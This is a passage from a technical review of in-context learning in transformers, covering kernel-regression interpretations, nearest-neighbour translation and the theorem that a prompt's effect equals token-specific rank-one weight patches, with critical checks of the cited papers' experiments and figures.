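Wang, Shi and Fox compared the layers on a synthetic sequence of 256 vectors with 64 entries each. Each vector depended on the one before it through a rule that changed a quarter of the way into the sequence. The layers had no trained parameters and had to predict the next vector's direction. Linear attention did worst. Least squares with equal weights kept a high error after the change because it could not give the old examples less weight. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys did not resemble the new queries, and a version that fits a local straight line instead of a local constant adapted better still.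 The test does not show how trained language models use these formulas.

### Do language models vote over the labels in a prompt?

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, make the stronger claim that language models predict labels by averaging the labels of similar examples in the prompt. Their theorem assumes that text comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits tokens. They prove that, as the number of examples grows, an ideal Bayesian predictor's label probabilities come close to a kernel regression over those examples. Part of the error bound depends on how much the task's text differs from the pretraining text and does not shrink with more examples.

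The theorem concerns an ideal predictor, and Han and colleagues call the link from their kernel to attention a "loose analogy". The proof also covers a slightly different estimator from the one in the theorem, because it divides by the number of examples instead of the total similarity.

They then tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers of 16 heads. For each head, they took its highest attention weight within each example, used these weights for a vote over the example labels, and compared the winner with the model's own answer. On the SST2 sentiment task, the best head agreed with the model on up to 89.2% of items. This table gives their results over six tasks, in percent:

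| Task | Agreement with model, best head per task | Agreement, one head for all tasks | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of best head's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 86.4 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | 83.6 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another) | 62.8 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 97.4 |
| Hate speech | 76.8 | 74.0 | 53.9 | 56.0 |
| Irony | 73.2 | 64.2 | 51.9 | 58.4 |
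| Offensive language | 76.8 | 74.0 | 54.2 | 56.0 |

The sentiment results are good evidence that some heads carry the information needed for such a vote. The MNLI results are not believable. If a head's vote is right on 97.4% of items and the model is right on 38.3%, the two can agree on at most 41%, so the reported agreement of 62.8% cannot be for the same head on the same data. The head results for hate speech and offensive language are identical, which looks like a copying error. Choosing the best of 448 heads by the same score that is reported also inflates the agreement.

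Han and colleagues found other signs of a vote. Attention concentrated on the label tokens, and simple linear predictors could recover the labels from the values there. The heads that voted best also tended, though only weakly, to attend to examples for which the model predicted similar next words when given each example alone. All these tests measured activations in an unmodified model, so they don't establish that its answer depends on these heads.

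Kernel regression explains why examples similar to the test question help, since they reduce the influence of irrelevant ones. It doesn't explain why the order of examples matters, or why models often still do well when the labels are random, even though kernel regression on random labels would give random answers. Han and colleagues acknowledge both problems. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that the kernel structure it describes emerges implicitly rather than by design.

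### Nearest-neighbour translation

In one kind of translation system, the vote is part of the design. *Nearest-neighbour machine translation* stores a key and a value for every word of a specialised corpus. The key is the model's hidden state just before the word, and the value is the word itself. At each step of a new translation, the system retrieves the most similar keys, lets their words vote with softmax weights, and mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

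$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{neighbours}}.$$

This has the same form as the gated identity, except that $\lambda$ is a fixed number that the user tunes. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation is Meta-Optimizer on Output Projection Layer*, drop the softmax from both terms and rewrite the mixture as a change to the model's last weight matrix $W_O$. For a hidden state $x$ and a temperature $T$, the mixture becomes

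$$\Big[(1-\lambda)\,W_O + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big]\,x.$$

The sum runs over the retrieved neighbours, so the matrix changes at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning of $W_O$ on the same neighbours would add $(v_j - p_j)\,k_j^\top$ for each one, where $p_j$ is the model's existing prediction. The retrieval formula omits $p_j$, so its update does not shrink for words that the model already predicts.

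Gao and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour translation with fine-tuning the output layer by the probability each gave to the correct next word. Averaged over five German–English datasets, nearest-neighbour translation differed from the fine-tuned model by 0.013 and from the original model by 0.083. They conclude that the two methods are highly similar. But positive and negative differences cancel in such an average, and the reported variance implies that the methods typically differ by about 0.14 per word. The typical difference from the original model is about 0.20, so the two methods are only modestly similar.

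Their translation scores give more information about fixed and changing updates. Here the fine-tuned output layer is one matrix, trained on the whole specialised corpus and used for every word.

| BLEU | IT | Law | Medical | Koran | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.35 | 45.48 | 40.06 | 16.26 | 39.12 |
| One fine-tuned output layer | 41.26 | 51.51 | 47.56 | 21.27 | 40.50 |
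| Nearest neighbours | 45.60 | 61.64 | 53.77 | 20.66 | 39.90 |
| Whole model fine-tuned | 49.08 | 63.61 | 58.43 | 22.99 | 41.57 |

Keeping all the examples worked much better than using one fixed matrix in three domains and slightly worse in two. Neither matched fine-tuning the whole model, which also changes the hidden states used as keys. Retrieval did especially badly on rare specialist words, because the model's hidden states for them were poor. Adding small trained adapter layers largely fixed this.

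### When the stored pairs depend on the prompt

In textbook kernel regression, the stored pairs are fixed data, as they are in the corpus used for nearest-neighbour translation. In a transformer, they are fixed only at the first layer. At later layers, the key and value of the fifth example depend on the first four, so adding or moving an example changes the stored pairs. A deep model can therefore be sensitive to the order of examples even though each head computes a weighted average that does not depend on order. The shift at a deep layer also depends on more than the query, since it includes the prompt's effects from earlier layers.

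The kernel regression formula applies to an instruction such as "answer in French", but its usual interpretation does not. The head averages the values of the instruction's tokens as it would any others, but those values are not correct outputs for their keys, and there is no unknown function that more tokens would help to estimate. Results about how kernel regression improves with more data therefore don't apply to such a prompt. The comparison between constant and linear fits still applies, because it requires only a shift for each query.

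## Writing a prompt as a rank-one update to the next layer's weights

A prompt can affect the MLP after attention only by changing the MLP's input, which the MLP first multiplies by a weight matrix. We can therefore get the same product by keeping the old input and changing the matrix. Dherin and colleagues proved this equivalence in a July 2025 paper, which they revised in June 2026.

### A patch for one token

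Leave out the skip connection for now, so that the attention output goes straight into the MLP. Let $a$ be the attention output for one token without the prompt, and $a + \delta$ the output with it, so that $\delta$ is the shift. The MLP's first layer computes $Wa + b$ without the prompt and $W(a+\delta) + b$ with it. We want a matrix $M$ that makes up the difference when we add it to $W$:

$$(W + M)\,a = W(a + \delta), \qquad\text{or}\qquad Ma = W\delta.$$

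As long as $a$ is not zero, one solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $W\delta$, because $a^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2$ cancels the denominator. With the updated weights, the first layer therefore gives exactly its prompted output, and so does the rest of the MLP, whatever nonlinearity follows. $\Delta W$ is a scalar multiple of the outer product of $W\delta$ and $a$, so its rank is one (or zero, if $W\delta = 0$).

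In the toy example, take $W$ to be the identity matrix. Without the prompt, both queries have $a = (1,0)$. For $q$, the shift is $(-0.75, 1.5)$, which gives

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.75 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W + \Delta W)\,a = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the prompted output for $q$. For $q'$, the first column of the patch is $(-0.25, 0.5)$ instead. At a single head, $\delta = \lambda(\Delta h - h)$, so the gate scales the patch just as it scales the shift.

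The condition $a \neq 0$ fails in the linear-attention version of the toy example, where the head outputs $(0,0)$ without the prompt. Any matrix maps a zero vector to zero. In a real block this hardly matters, because the token's own hidden state is part of the MLP's input.

Linear attention also shows how much depends on which weights we patch. There, adding the fixed matrix $W_P$ to the head replaces the prompt for every query. But if we patch the MLP instead, the shift is $\delta = W_P\,q$ and Dherin and colleagues get

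$$\Delta W = W\,W_P\,\frac{q\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2},$$

which changes with the token. The MLP receives $a$, not $q$, so its patch has to supply the information about the query that the attention head would have used.

### Why this patch is the smallest, and which others work

Measure the size of a matrix by its *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Any matrix $M$ that solves $Ma = W\delta$ differs from $\Delta W$ by some matrix $N$ with $Na = 0$. The rows of $\Delta W$ are all multiples of $a$, and the rows of $N$ are all at right angles to $a$. By Pythagoras' theorem,

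$$\lVert M\rVert_F^2 = \lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2 + \lVert N\rVert_F^2,$$

so $M$ is smallest when $N = 0$. Dherin and colleagues reach the same result with Lagrange multipliers and call $\Delta W$ the *minimal token-patch*. It leaves the layer's response to any input at right angles to $a$ unchanged.

Other rank-one patches do the job equally well for this token. They all have the form

$$\frac{(W\delta)\,w^\top}{w \cdot a}$$

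for some vector $w$ with $w \cdot a \neq 0$, and $w = a$ gives the smallest. In the toy example, $w = (1,1)$ gives a matrix with $(-0.75, 1.5)$ in both columns. Its norm is 2.37 instead of 1.68, and it maps $a$ to the same place. But it also shifts the input $(0,1)$ by $(-0.75, 1.5)$, whereas the minimal patch leaves that input alone. The choice of $w$ only affects what the patch would do to other inputs, and the prompt's effect on this token gives no guidance about that.

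We don't even need a matrix. Adding the vector $W\delta$ to the bias $b$ has the same effect on this token. The two methods differ on another input $a'$, where the bias still adds $W\delta$ but the minimal patch adds

$$\frac{a \cdot a'}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,W\delta.$$

The patch therefore acts like a steering vector whose strength is proportional to the new input's component along the old input, $a$. Its effect doubles for an input of $2a$ and reverses for $-a$.

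Still more patches become possible if only the MLP's output has to be right. A function such as ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so different inputs can give the same output. Dherin and colleagues set these additional patches aside because finding them all is intractable.

### The skip connection needs a bias change

In a real block, the hidden state after attention goes into the MLP and is also carried past it, to be added to the MLP's output. From here on, let $a$ be this whole hidden state without the prompt, including the token's own contribution. The block computes

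$$a + W_2\, f(Wa + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix patch corrects the MLP's term, but the $a$ in front still lacks $\delta$. Adding $\delta$ to the final bias $b_2$ supplies it. For a numerical check, let $W$ and $W_2$ be identity matrices, let $f$ be ReLU, start with zero biases, and treat the toy output $(1,0)$ as the whole hidden state:

| For the query $q$ | Carried past the MLP | MLP output | Block output |
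|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| With the prompt | (0.25, 1.5) | (0.25, 1.5) | (0.5, 3) |
| Matrix patch only | (1, 0) | (0.25, 1.5) | (1.25, 1.5) |
| Matrix patch and bias change | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 3) | (0.5, 3) |

For this token, the bias change acts like a steering vector added just after the MLP. Dherin and colleagues note this resemblance and compare the matrix patch to ROME, which inserts facts into a model through rank-one changes to MLP weights. They conclude that steering vectors and rank-one edits are both aspects of the implicit weight change that a context induces.

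The algebra doesn't establish that conclusion, because a steering vector is the same for every token it acts on, while this bias change differs from token to token. The split into a matrix and a vector is also a convenience. Adding $\delta$ to the hidden state between attention and the MLP gives both routes their prompted input without changing any weights. The two patches reproduce the effect of that addition using only the MLP's parameters.

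### Stacking layers, and patching every remaining token

With both changes, the block's output for the token equals its prompted output, so the token enters the next layer with its prompted hidden state. We can then compute patches for that layer in the same way, and so on through the last layer. By induction, the final output also matches the prompted one.

At each layer, $\delta$ is now the difference between two attention outputs for the *same* prompted hidden state, one with the prompt's keys and values and one without. Above the first layer, the full shift also included a term $h - h^0$ for the prompt's effects carried up from lower layers. That term is absent here because the patches to lower layers already supply those effects.

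The prompt drops out only if the other remaining tokens also have the hidden states they would have had with the prompt, since each token attends to keys and values computed from those states. Each remaining token therefore needs its own patches at each layer. With 50 remaining tokens and 32 layers, that can mean 1,600 matrix patches and 1,600 bias changes. An ordinary transformer uses one $W$ per layer for all positions, so the software would have to swap in different weights for every token. Each newly generated token would need another set. Dherin and colleagues also approximate many of these token patches with a single fixed "thought patch", so the result is no longer exact.

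Dherin and colleagues contrast their theorem with *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which adds bias terms to make a prompt's effect permanent in a model with linearised attention. According to Dherin and colleagues, that paper also proves that standard architectures don't allow such a conversion, but the MLP layers escape this limit. The two results concern different kinds of change, though, because the added bias terms stay in place for later queries, whereas a token-patch applies only to its own token.

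### Other positions and layer normalisation

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the theorem to any token, any layer and the pre-norm design of most current models. It also corrects an earlier treatment of skip connections by Dherin and colleagues, in which the MLP received the attention output without the token's own hidden state. Dherin and colleagues included the hidden state in their June 2026 revision. They describe the blocks there as pre-norm, but their formula normalises the sum after each step, as the original transformer did.

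In a true pre-norm block, the MLP receives a normalised copy of the hidden state. Call this copy $f$ without the prompt and $g$ with it. The patches become

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(g - f)\,f^\top}{\lVert f\rVert^2}, \qquad \Delta b_2 = \delta.$$

The matrix patch depends on $g - f$, the difference between the normalised vectors, while the bias change still uses the plain shift $\delta$, because the running total is not normalised. Normalisation is not linear, so $g - f$ is generally not a rescaled copy of $\delta$.

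When Innocenti and Achour extend the result to any token, they still feed the patched block the last token alone, even when they want the output for another position. The patch must then make up for the difference between the two tokens as well as for the missing context. For example, it can make the block process a question mark as if it were the word "Paris" earlier in the text. This works because, for any nonzero input and any desired product, there is a rank-one matrix that maps the input to that product.

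### Blocks without biases

Many current models have no biases, so there is no $b_2$ to change. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) identifies other parameters that can absorb the shift. Three of its four authors also worked on the original theorem.

Their main case is Google's Gemma. Its MLP multiplies the input by two matrices, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, combines the two results entry by entry, and multiplies by a third matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$. It then normalises the output and multiplies each entry by a trained scale, stored in a vector $m$. Both input matrices need a rank-one patch of the kind above. If $y$ is the normalised output before scaling, the scale has to change by

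$$\Delta m_i = \frac{\delta_i}{y_i} \quad\text{for every entry } i.$$

This is exact if no entry of $y$ is zero, but it can require very large changes. For example, if the shift is 0.5 and $y_i$ is 0.001, the scale changes by 500. A more stable version first changes $W_{\text{down}}$ to bring the output as close as possible to its target, then uses $m$ only for the remainder.

For other designs, Goldwaser and colleagues give these ways to restore the shift:

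| Design of the block | Change that restores the shift |
|---|---|
| Bias at the end of the MLP | add $\delta$ to the bias |
| No bias, as in Llama and Falcon | add $\delta y^\top/\lVert y\rVert^2$ to the last matrix, where $y$ is that matrix's input |
| Trained scale after normalisation, as in Gemma | change each entry of the scale by $\delta_i/y_i$ |
| Several MLPs with weighted outputs ("mixture of experts"), as in Mixtral | make each active MLP add $\delta/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the weights |
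| Attention and MLP side by side, as in GPT-J | add the whole shift through the MLP's output parameters |

One theorem covers these cases. An exact patch exists if changing the parameters in the first part of the MLP can reproduce the effect of any change in its input (*input controllability*), and changing the parameters in the last part can add any vector to its output (*output controllability*). Both conditions assume nonzero activations.

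Output controllability can fail if a block normalises its MLP output and then applies a *fixed* scale. This limits the output's length, so no patch can change the output by more than $2\sqrt{d}$ times the largest scale, where $d$ is the number of entries, but a shift from attention can be larger. Goldwaser and colleagues say that no real-world architecture has this design.

### Checking the formulas on trained models

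Dherin and colleagues checked the stacked theorem on a 10-layer transformer with 32-dimensional hidden states, trained to solve regression problems with two-dimensional inputs from up to 100 examples. Over 100 test problems, each block's output with the prompt matched its output with the patches to about $10^{-6}$, a difference of the size expected from rounding. Innocenti and Achour found a similarly close match in a five-layer model.

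Goldwaser and colleagues ran the test on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights and a Falcon model with 7 billion. One prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They first ran the original model on the full text and recorded the hidden state after every layer. They then computed each layer's patch from the output of the patched layer below, so later patches could correct earlier rounding errors. They repeated this for every generated token. The patches absorbed the prompt and all the text so far, so the patched model received only one token at a time.

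With 32-bit numbers, the patched Gemma model always chose the same next token as the original. With bfloat16, a common format that keeps only two or three significant digits, the two agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and the more stable patches raised this to 100%. The patched Falcon model matched the original on every token in both formats because it has no normalisation after the MLP to introduce errors. The method also worked when the prompt included an image.

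These tests confirm the algebra and the code and reveal a numerical problem, but they could hardly have shown anything else, because the procedure takes its targets from the prompted run. When the two models disagreed on a token, the researchers made the patched model continue with the original's choice, so the test doesn't measure how errors would build up in free generation.

The location of a patch is not evidence of where the model uses its prompt, because patching different sets of layers can reproduce the prompt's effect. The next token depends only on the last layer's output, so in theory patching that layer is enough. In tests this caused numerical errors, but patching just the last few layers reduced accuracy only slightly. Goldwaser and colleagues spread the change over all layers partly because that keeps the individual patches small.

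### An identity that holds for any network

The theorem holds for random weights and for a prompt of random words. It also holds if we replace attention with a recurrent layer, or with any other layer whose output can depend on a context. Dherin and colleagues infer that in-context learning may depend less on the details of attention than on the ability of ordinary networks to turn a changed input into changed weights.

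This generality limits what the theorem can explain. An untrained transformer also has exact patches, so they cannot explain why only a trained one learns tasks from its prompt. The theorem also doesn't help explain why some prompts work and others fail, since every prompt has patches.

In blocks like GPT-J's, it is especially clear that the weight update doesn't describe anything the MLP does. The MLP runs in parallel with attention and receives the layer's input directly, so with that input held fixed, it computes exactly the same thing with and without the prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues can still describe the prompt's effect as an update to the MLP's weights, because the MLP's output is a convenient place to add the missing vector.

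A patch contains no new information about the model, since computing it requires $\delta$, which comes from running the prompt. Researchers can look directly at $\delta$ to see how a prompt affects a layer. Goldwaser and colleagues hope that the patches will help researchers inspect how a prompt's meaning enters the weights, but they state that the equivalence does not imply that a transformer carries out this computation.

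In the blog post *In-Context Learning Demystified?*, Innocenti (2025) summarises the theorem as a transformer block implicitly using its context to modify its MLP weights. A shorter summary that dropped "implicitly" would be misleading, because the stored weights never change.

### Gradient descent, one token at a time

Dherin and colleagues connect the patches to learning by adding the prompt's tokens one by one. Let $W_i$ be the patched matrix that stands in for the first $i$ tokens. Each patch starts from the same $W_0$ and $a$, so going from $i$ to $i+1$ tokens changes the matrix by

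$$W_{i+1} - W_i = \frac{W_0\,(A_{i+1} - A_i)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2},$$

where $A_i$ is the attention output with $i$ prompt tokens. This has the form of a gradient step with learning rate $1/\lVert a\rVert^2$ on a loss that is linear in $W$ and different for every token.

They concede that any sequence of additions to $W$ can be written in this form. Adding any matrix $G_i$ to $W$ is a gradient step on a linear loss with slope proportional to $-G_i$. Like the linear loss for the outer products in linear attention, this loss has no minimum.

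They reply that the content lies in the structure of the steps. Each step measures how much one more token changes the attention output, and is zero if the token doesn't change it. With linear attention and suitable weights, the steps add up to one gradient step on the squared error over all the examples, as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. This shows that a model *can* take such a step, but the result doesn't carry over to trained models with softmax attention.

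The structural point is correct but is weak evidence of learning. If we repeat the toy prompt token, its gate for $q$ rises from $3/4$ with one copy to $6/7$ with two and $9/10$ with three. Successive steps change the first column of $W$ by 0.75, 0.107 and 0.043 times $(-1,2)$. The steps shrink because each new copy has less influence on an average that already contains the others. Steps also shrink when a training run converges, but this head isn't learning a task.

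Dherin and colleagues also derive a second version, in which they remove the prompt's tokens from the front and absorb each into the weights. Each token then multiplies the current matrix by one more factor, so the final matrix is

$$W_0 \prod_{i=1}^{n} (I + B_i),$$

with the factors in the order of the tokens and a rank-one matrix $B_i$ for token $i$. They suggest that joining two pieces of text corresponds to multiplying their matrices, and that this could lead to a formal theory of prompt engineering. However, each factor depends on all the tokens after it, including the query. A phrase has no matrix of its own that one could compute once and reuse in another prompt.

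### Comparison with fine-tuning

Dherin and colleagues also reply with an experiment, in which they gave a one-layer transformer trained on regression prompts examples of a new problem in two ways. In one, they put the first $i$ examples in the prompt and computed the token-patch for a test input. In the other, they fine-tuned the MLP's first matrix on the same examples, one at a time, with a tuned learning rate. Test error fell similarly with both methods, and the two sets of weight changes were highly aligned by cosine similarity.

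This is the only result in the paper that links the patches of a softmax model to a task, but it is only suggestive. The similar error curves are weak evidence, because any two methods that solve the problem will reduce the error. The problems also had only two unknown coefficients, which left little room for methods to differ. The alignment is more interesting, but Dherin and colleagues describe no comparison with an untrained model, the baseline that Deutch and colleagues used against earlier claims about language models. One layer trained on regression is also very different from a language model.

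### Attention against a recurrent layer

Dherin and colleagues then replaced attention with a recurrent layer of similar size, which reads the examples in order and updates a single state vector after each one. They measured how much each added example changed the patch. The changes shrank smoothly towards zero with attention but stayed large and erratic with the recurrent layer. They offer this difference as a mechanistic explanation of why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning.

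The formula for a single step gives the size of each change as $\lVert W_0(A_{i+1} - A_i)\rVert / \lVert a\rVert$. The experiment therefore measures how far one more example moves the layer's output after multiplication by $W_0$, which one could measure without mentioning weight updates. An average over many examples changes less with each new example, almost automatically. If all tokens get equal attention, the hundredth moves the average 1% of the way to its value, even in untrained attention. A recurrent layer that rewrites its state at every step won't necessarily settle in this way. The instability may well harm in-context learning, but the experiment doesn't establish that it causes the errors, and it covers only one kind of recurrent layer.

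### How similar are the patches of different tokens?

The patches can be proved to exist, but how similar they are to one another has to be measured. Innocenti and Achour did this in their regression model by computing the cosine between the patches for different positions. For a given problem, the pattern of similarities between tokens looked much the same in every layer, but the last token's patches in different layers showed no consistent relation.

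Their set-up makes these similarities hard to interpret. They always feed the block the last token, so every patch in a layer has the same row vector $f^\top$, and the cosine between two patches reduces to the cosine between $W(g_i - f)$ and $W(g_j - f)$. Both vectors contain $-Wf$, which can make unrelated tokens look aligned, much as a shared term inflated one of Dai and colleagues' measures. The vectors also include differences between the tokens. Isolating the prompt's effect would require computing each token's patch from its own hidden state without the prompt.

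## Whether one fixed patch can replace a prompt

A token-patch reproduces a prompt's effect exactly, but only for one token. Replacing the prompt would take a single weight change that works for every later token. Stored keys and values can replace a prompt exactly, but the model still has to attend to them. Under softmax attention, a fixed change to the model's ordinary weights generally can't reproduce the prompt's effect exactly, so we have to measure how close it can come.

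### When two tokens give the MLP the same input

In the toy example without a skip connection, $q$ and $q'$ both get an attention output of $(1,0)$ from the context alone, so the MLP receives the same input for both. With the prompt, its input would be $(0.25, 1.5)$ for $q$ and $(0.75, 0.5)$ for $q'$. The two token-patches therefore map $(1,0)$ to different vectors, which no single matrix can do. Changing the rest of the MLP doesn't help either, because an MLP gives only one output for each input.

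A skip connection helps because it adds the token's own hidden state to the attention output. Take four tokens with the states in the table below, and let each token's query equal its state. The context gives each of them $(1,0)$, so the MLP's inputs now all differ. We can then look for one matrix and one bias that turn these inputs into the right shifts:

| State and query | MLP input without prompt | Gate | Prompt's shift | Shift from one matrix and bias |
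|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1/4 | (−0.25, 0.5) | (−0.25, 0.5) |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1/2 | (−0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 3/4 | (−0.75, 1.5) | (−0.75, 1.5) |
| (2, 0) | (3, 0) | 9/10 | (−0.9, 1.8) | (−1, 2) |

The matrix has $(-0.25, 0.5)$ as its first column, and the bias is the same vector. Together they fit three tokens exactly and miss the fourth by 11%. The gate is a sigmoid function of the query, so it levels off and stays below 1, while the fitted shift grows linearly. For the state $(3,0)$, the fitted shift would correspond to a gate of 1.25.

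If we could change all the weights of a large MLP, we could fit any finite number of tokens whose inputs all differ, including these four. But the next token may have a different context. Suppose the text contains ten copies of the context token instead of one. The context-only output is still $(1,0)$, so the token with state $(1,0)$ still gives the MLP the input $(2,0)$. However, its gate falls from $3/4$ to $3/13$, and the required shift changes from $(-0.75, 1.5)$ to about $(-0.23, 0.46)$. No single change to this MLP can produce both shifts from the same input.

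Innocenti and Achour stack the patches for all positions into one tall matrix and note that its rank is still one. Each position has its own block of rows in that matrix, so the token-patches remain separate and do not merge into one. The rank is one because their set-up gives every patch the same row vector.

### An exact conversion for linear attention

In linear attention, adding the matrix $W_P$ to a head replaces the prompt for every query. In *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, Chen, Hu and colleagues ask whether a model could achieve this by changing only the weights it already has. Let the rows of $X'$ be the prompt's hidden states and the rows of $X$ those of the remaining text. They look for new key and value matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ such that, for every $X$,

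$$W_1^\top X^\top X\, W_2 = W_K^\top X^\top X\, W_V + W_K^\top X'^\top X'\, W_V.$$

If $X = 0$, every term vanishes except the last, which is the prompt's contribution and is generally not zero. So no choice of $W_1$ and $W_2$ works for every text.

This argument has a small gap. When all the hidden states are zero, so are the queries, and the head outputs zero with or without the prompt. We can close the gap by halving the hidden states instead of setting them to zero. The context's contribution to the output then falls to an eighth, because the queries, keys and values all halve. The prompt's contribution falls only to a half, because its keys and values stay the same. Without biases, a head that attends to the context alone can only produce outputs that fall to an eighth, whatever its query, key and value matrices are, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion holds.

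They get around the obstacle by adding new parameters. With the feature map $\phi$ and the usual normalisation, their modified head computes

$$o(q) = \frac{\big(\sum_{j \in C} v_j\,\phi(k_j)^\top + b_{KV}\big)\,\phi(q)}{\big(\sum_{j \in C}\phi(k_j) + b_D\big)\cdot\phi(q)}.$$

To convert a prompt, Chen and colleagues set $b_{KV}$ to $\sum_{j\in P} v_j\,\phi(k_j)^\top$ and $b_D$ to $\sum_{j\in P}\phi(k_j)$ at every layer. Because $b_D$ is in the denominator, the converted head keeps the context-dependent gate. The proof requires causal attention, relative position encoding, and a normalising term that splits into a prompt part and a context part. With rotary embeddings, the formula rotates the stored terms to allow for the prompt's length. Chen and colleagues put the size of the new biases at about 1% of the model's parameters.

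Experiments confirmed that the conversion is exact up to rounding. Across five sizes of linear transformer, the relative difference between the next-token scores of the converted and prompted models was between $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $4 \times 10^{-6}$. Another experiment used a 12-layer model trained on strings in which certain letters must always be followed by the same letter that followed them the first time. The model predicted 99.95% of these repeated letters correctly with the earlier part of the string in its prompt, 2.23% without it, and 99.95% after conversion.

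The conversion was much less accurate for GPT-2, which uses softmax attention. Chen and colleagues approximated the exponential kernel with a finite set of random features for the prompt's tokens only and kept the exact kernel for the rest of the text. This reduced the relative error in the next-token scores from 16.56% to 9.17%, removing a little less than half the difference that the prompt makes. In one example, the prompt stated where Bill Gates was born, and the converted model completed "He is the CEO of" with "Microsoft". The unconverted model without the prompt named a cryptocurrency exchange. Chen and colleagues expect accuracy on larger models to depend on better approximations to the kernel.

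### Exact for each token, inexact for all of them

Chen and colleagues' argument concerns only the attention matrices in linear attention, so it is narrower than the general impossibility proof that Dherin and colleagues take it to be. Chen and colleagues say that exact conversion isn't possible for softmax models but do not prove it, and they leave changes to the MLP for future work.

Their argument also doesn't conflict with the token-patch theorem, because the argument rules out only a change that works for every text. Attention weights can also absorb a prompt for a single token. If a layer's heads produce a nonzero output without the prompt, a rank-one change to the matrix that maps this output back to the residual stream can reproduce the prompt's effect on that token. MLP weights are therefore no better than attention weights at absorbing a prompt. For both, the hard part is finding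 one patch that works for many tokens at once.

Dherin and colleagues accept this in their conclusion, where they say their formula suggests that a fixed update can't represent a context exactly in general transformer blocks. They then look for the best approximate update.

### Fitting one matrix to many token-patches

Choose $n$ calibration tokens. Let $a_i$ be the MLP's input for token $i$ without the prompt and $\delta_i$ its shift. A fixed matrix $M$ should satisfy $Ma_i = W\delta_i$ for each token, as its own token-patch does. Since this is usually impossible for all of them, Dherin and colleagues minimise the total squared error

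$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert Ma_i - W\delta_i\rVert^2,$$

and call the solution a *thought patch*. This is ordinary linear regression, with the MLP's inputs as the data and the required changes as the targets.

They tested it on a one-layer transformer trained on regression prompts. For a given prompt, they fitted the patch to between 1 and 100 calibration queries, then compared the patched model with the prompted one on 100 new queries. With few calibration queries, the patch overfitted, doing much better on those queries than on new ones. As they added calibration queries, the gap narrowed and the patched model's error on new queries approached the prompted model's. They plot these errors but don't list the values.

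The result is encouraging, but the task suits a fixed matrix unusually well. The correct answer to each query is a linear function of the query, so the patch needs to supply a nearly linear function. Removing the prompt also left the query as the only token, so no other context could change the gate.

### Thought vectors and thought matrices

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, apply the same idea to a language model. They approximate the two parts of the token-patch separately. The *thought vector* replaces the bias changes and is the average shift,

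$$\bar\delta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i.$$

The *thought matrix* replaces the matrix patches and solves the regression above:

$$M = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} W\delta_i\,a_i^\top\Big)Z^{-1}, \qquad Z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i a_i^\top.$$

For the four tokens in the earlier table, with $W$ as the identity matrix, every shift is a multiple of $(-1,2)$. The table gives that multiple for the prompt and for each part of the thought patch:

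| State | Prompt | Thought vector | Thought matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| (2, 0) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.01 |

Even a perfect matrix would leave an error in the copy of the hidden state that bypasses the MLP, because the same correction vector is added to this copy for every token. For the state $(-1,0)$, adding the vector moves the copy further from its prompted value.

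The formula for $M$ requires $Z$ to be invertible, so the inputs $a_i$ must span the whole space. With fewer tokens than dimensions, infinitely many matrices achieve the smallest error, and if the inputs are linearly independent, all of these matrices fit the calibration tokens perfectly. They can still behave very differently on new tokens. Mazzawi and colleagues suggest adding a small multiple of the identity to $Z$, as ridge regression does. Most of their experiments used no such term, although their model's hidden states have 1,152 dimensions and five or ten short examples probably contain at most a few hundred tokens.

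Mazzawi and colleagues also say that the formula explains why low-rank edits work, because $M$ is a sum of rank-one matrices. But any matrix can be written as such a sum. $M$ has low rank only if the shifts lie along a few directions, as they do in the toy example.

To patch a whole model, they run it with the instruction and record the attention outputs at every layer. They then run the patched model on the same text without the instruction, compute the remaining differences at each layer, and add a fraction of the resulting vector and matrix to the weights. Both runs include the answer the model gave with the instruction, so each token has a counterpart. Gemma has no bias at the end of its MLP, so instead of the thought vector they fit a change to the last MLP matrix, which lets the correction vary between tokens.

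### Results on Gemma 3 1B

All the experiments used Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights. This table compares the original model with its instruction to the patched model without it:

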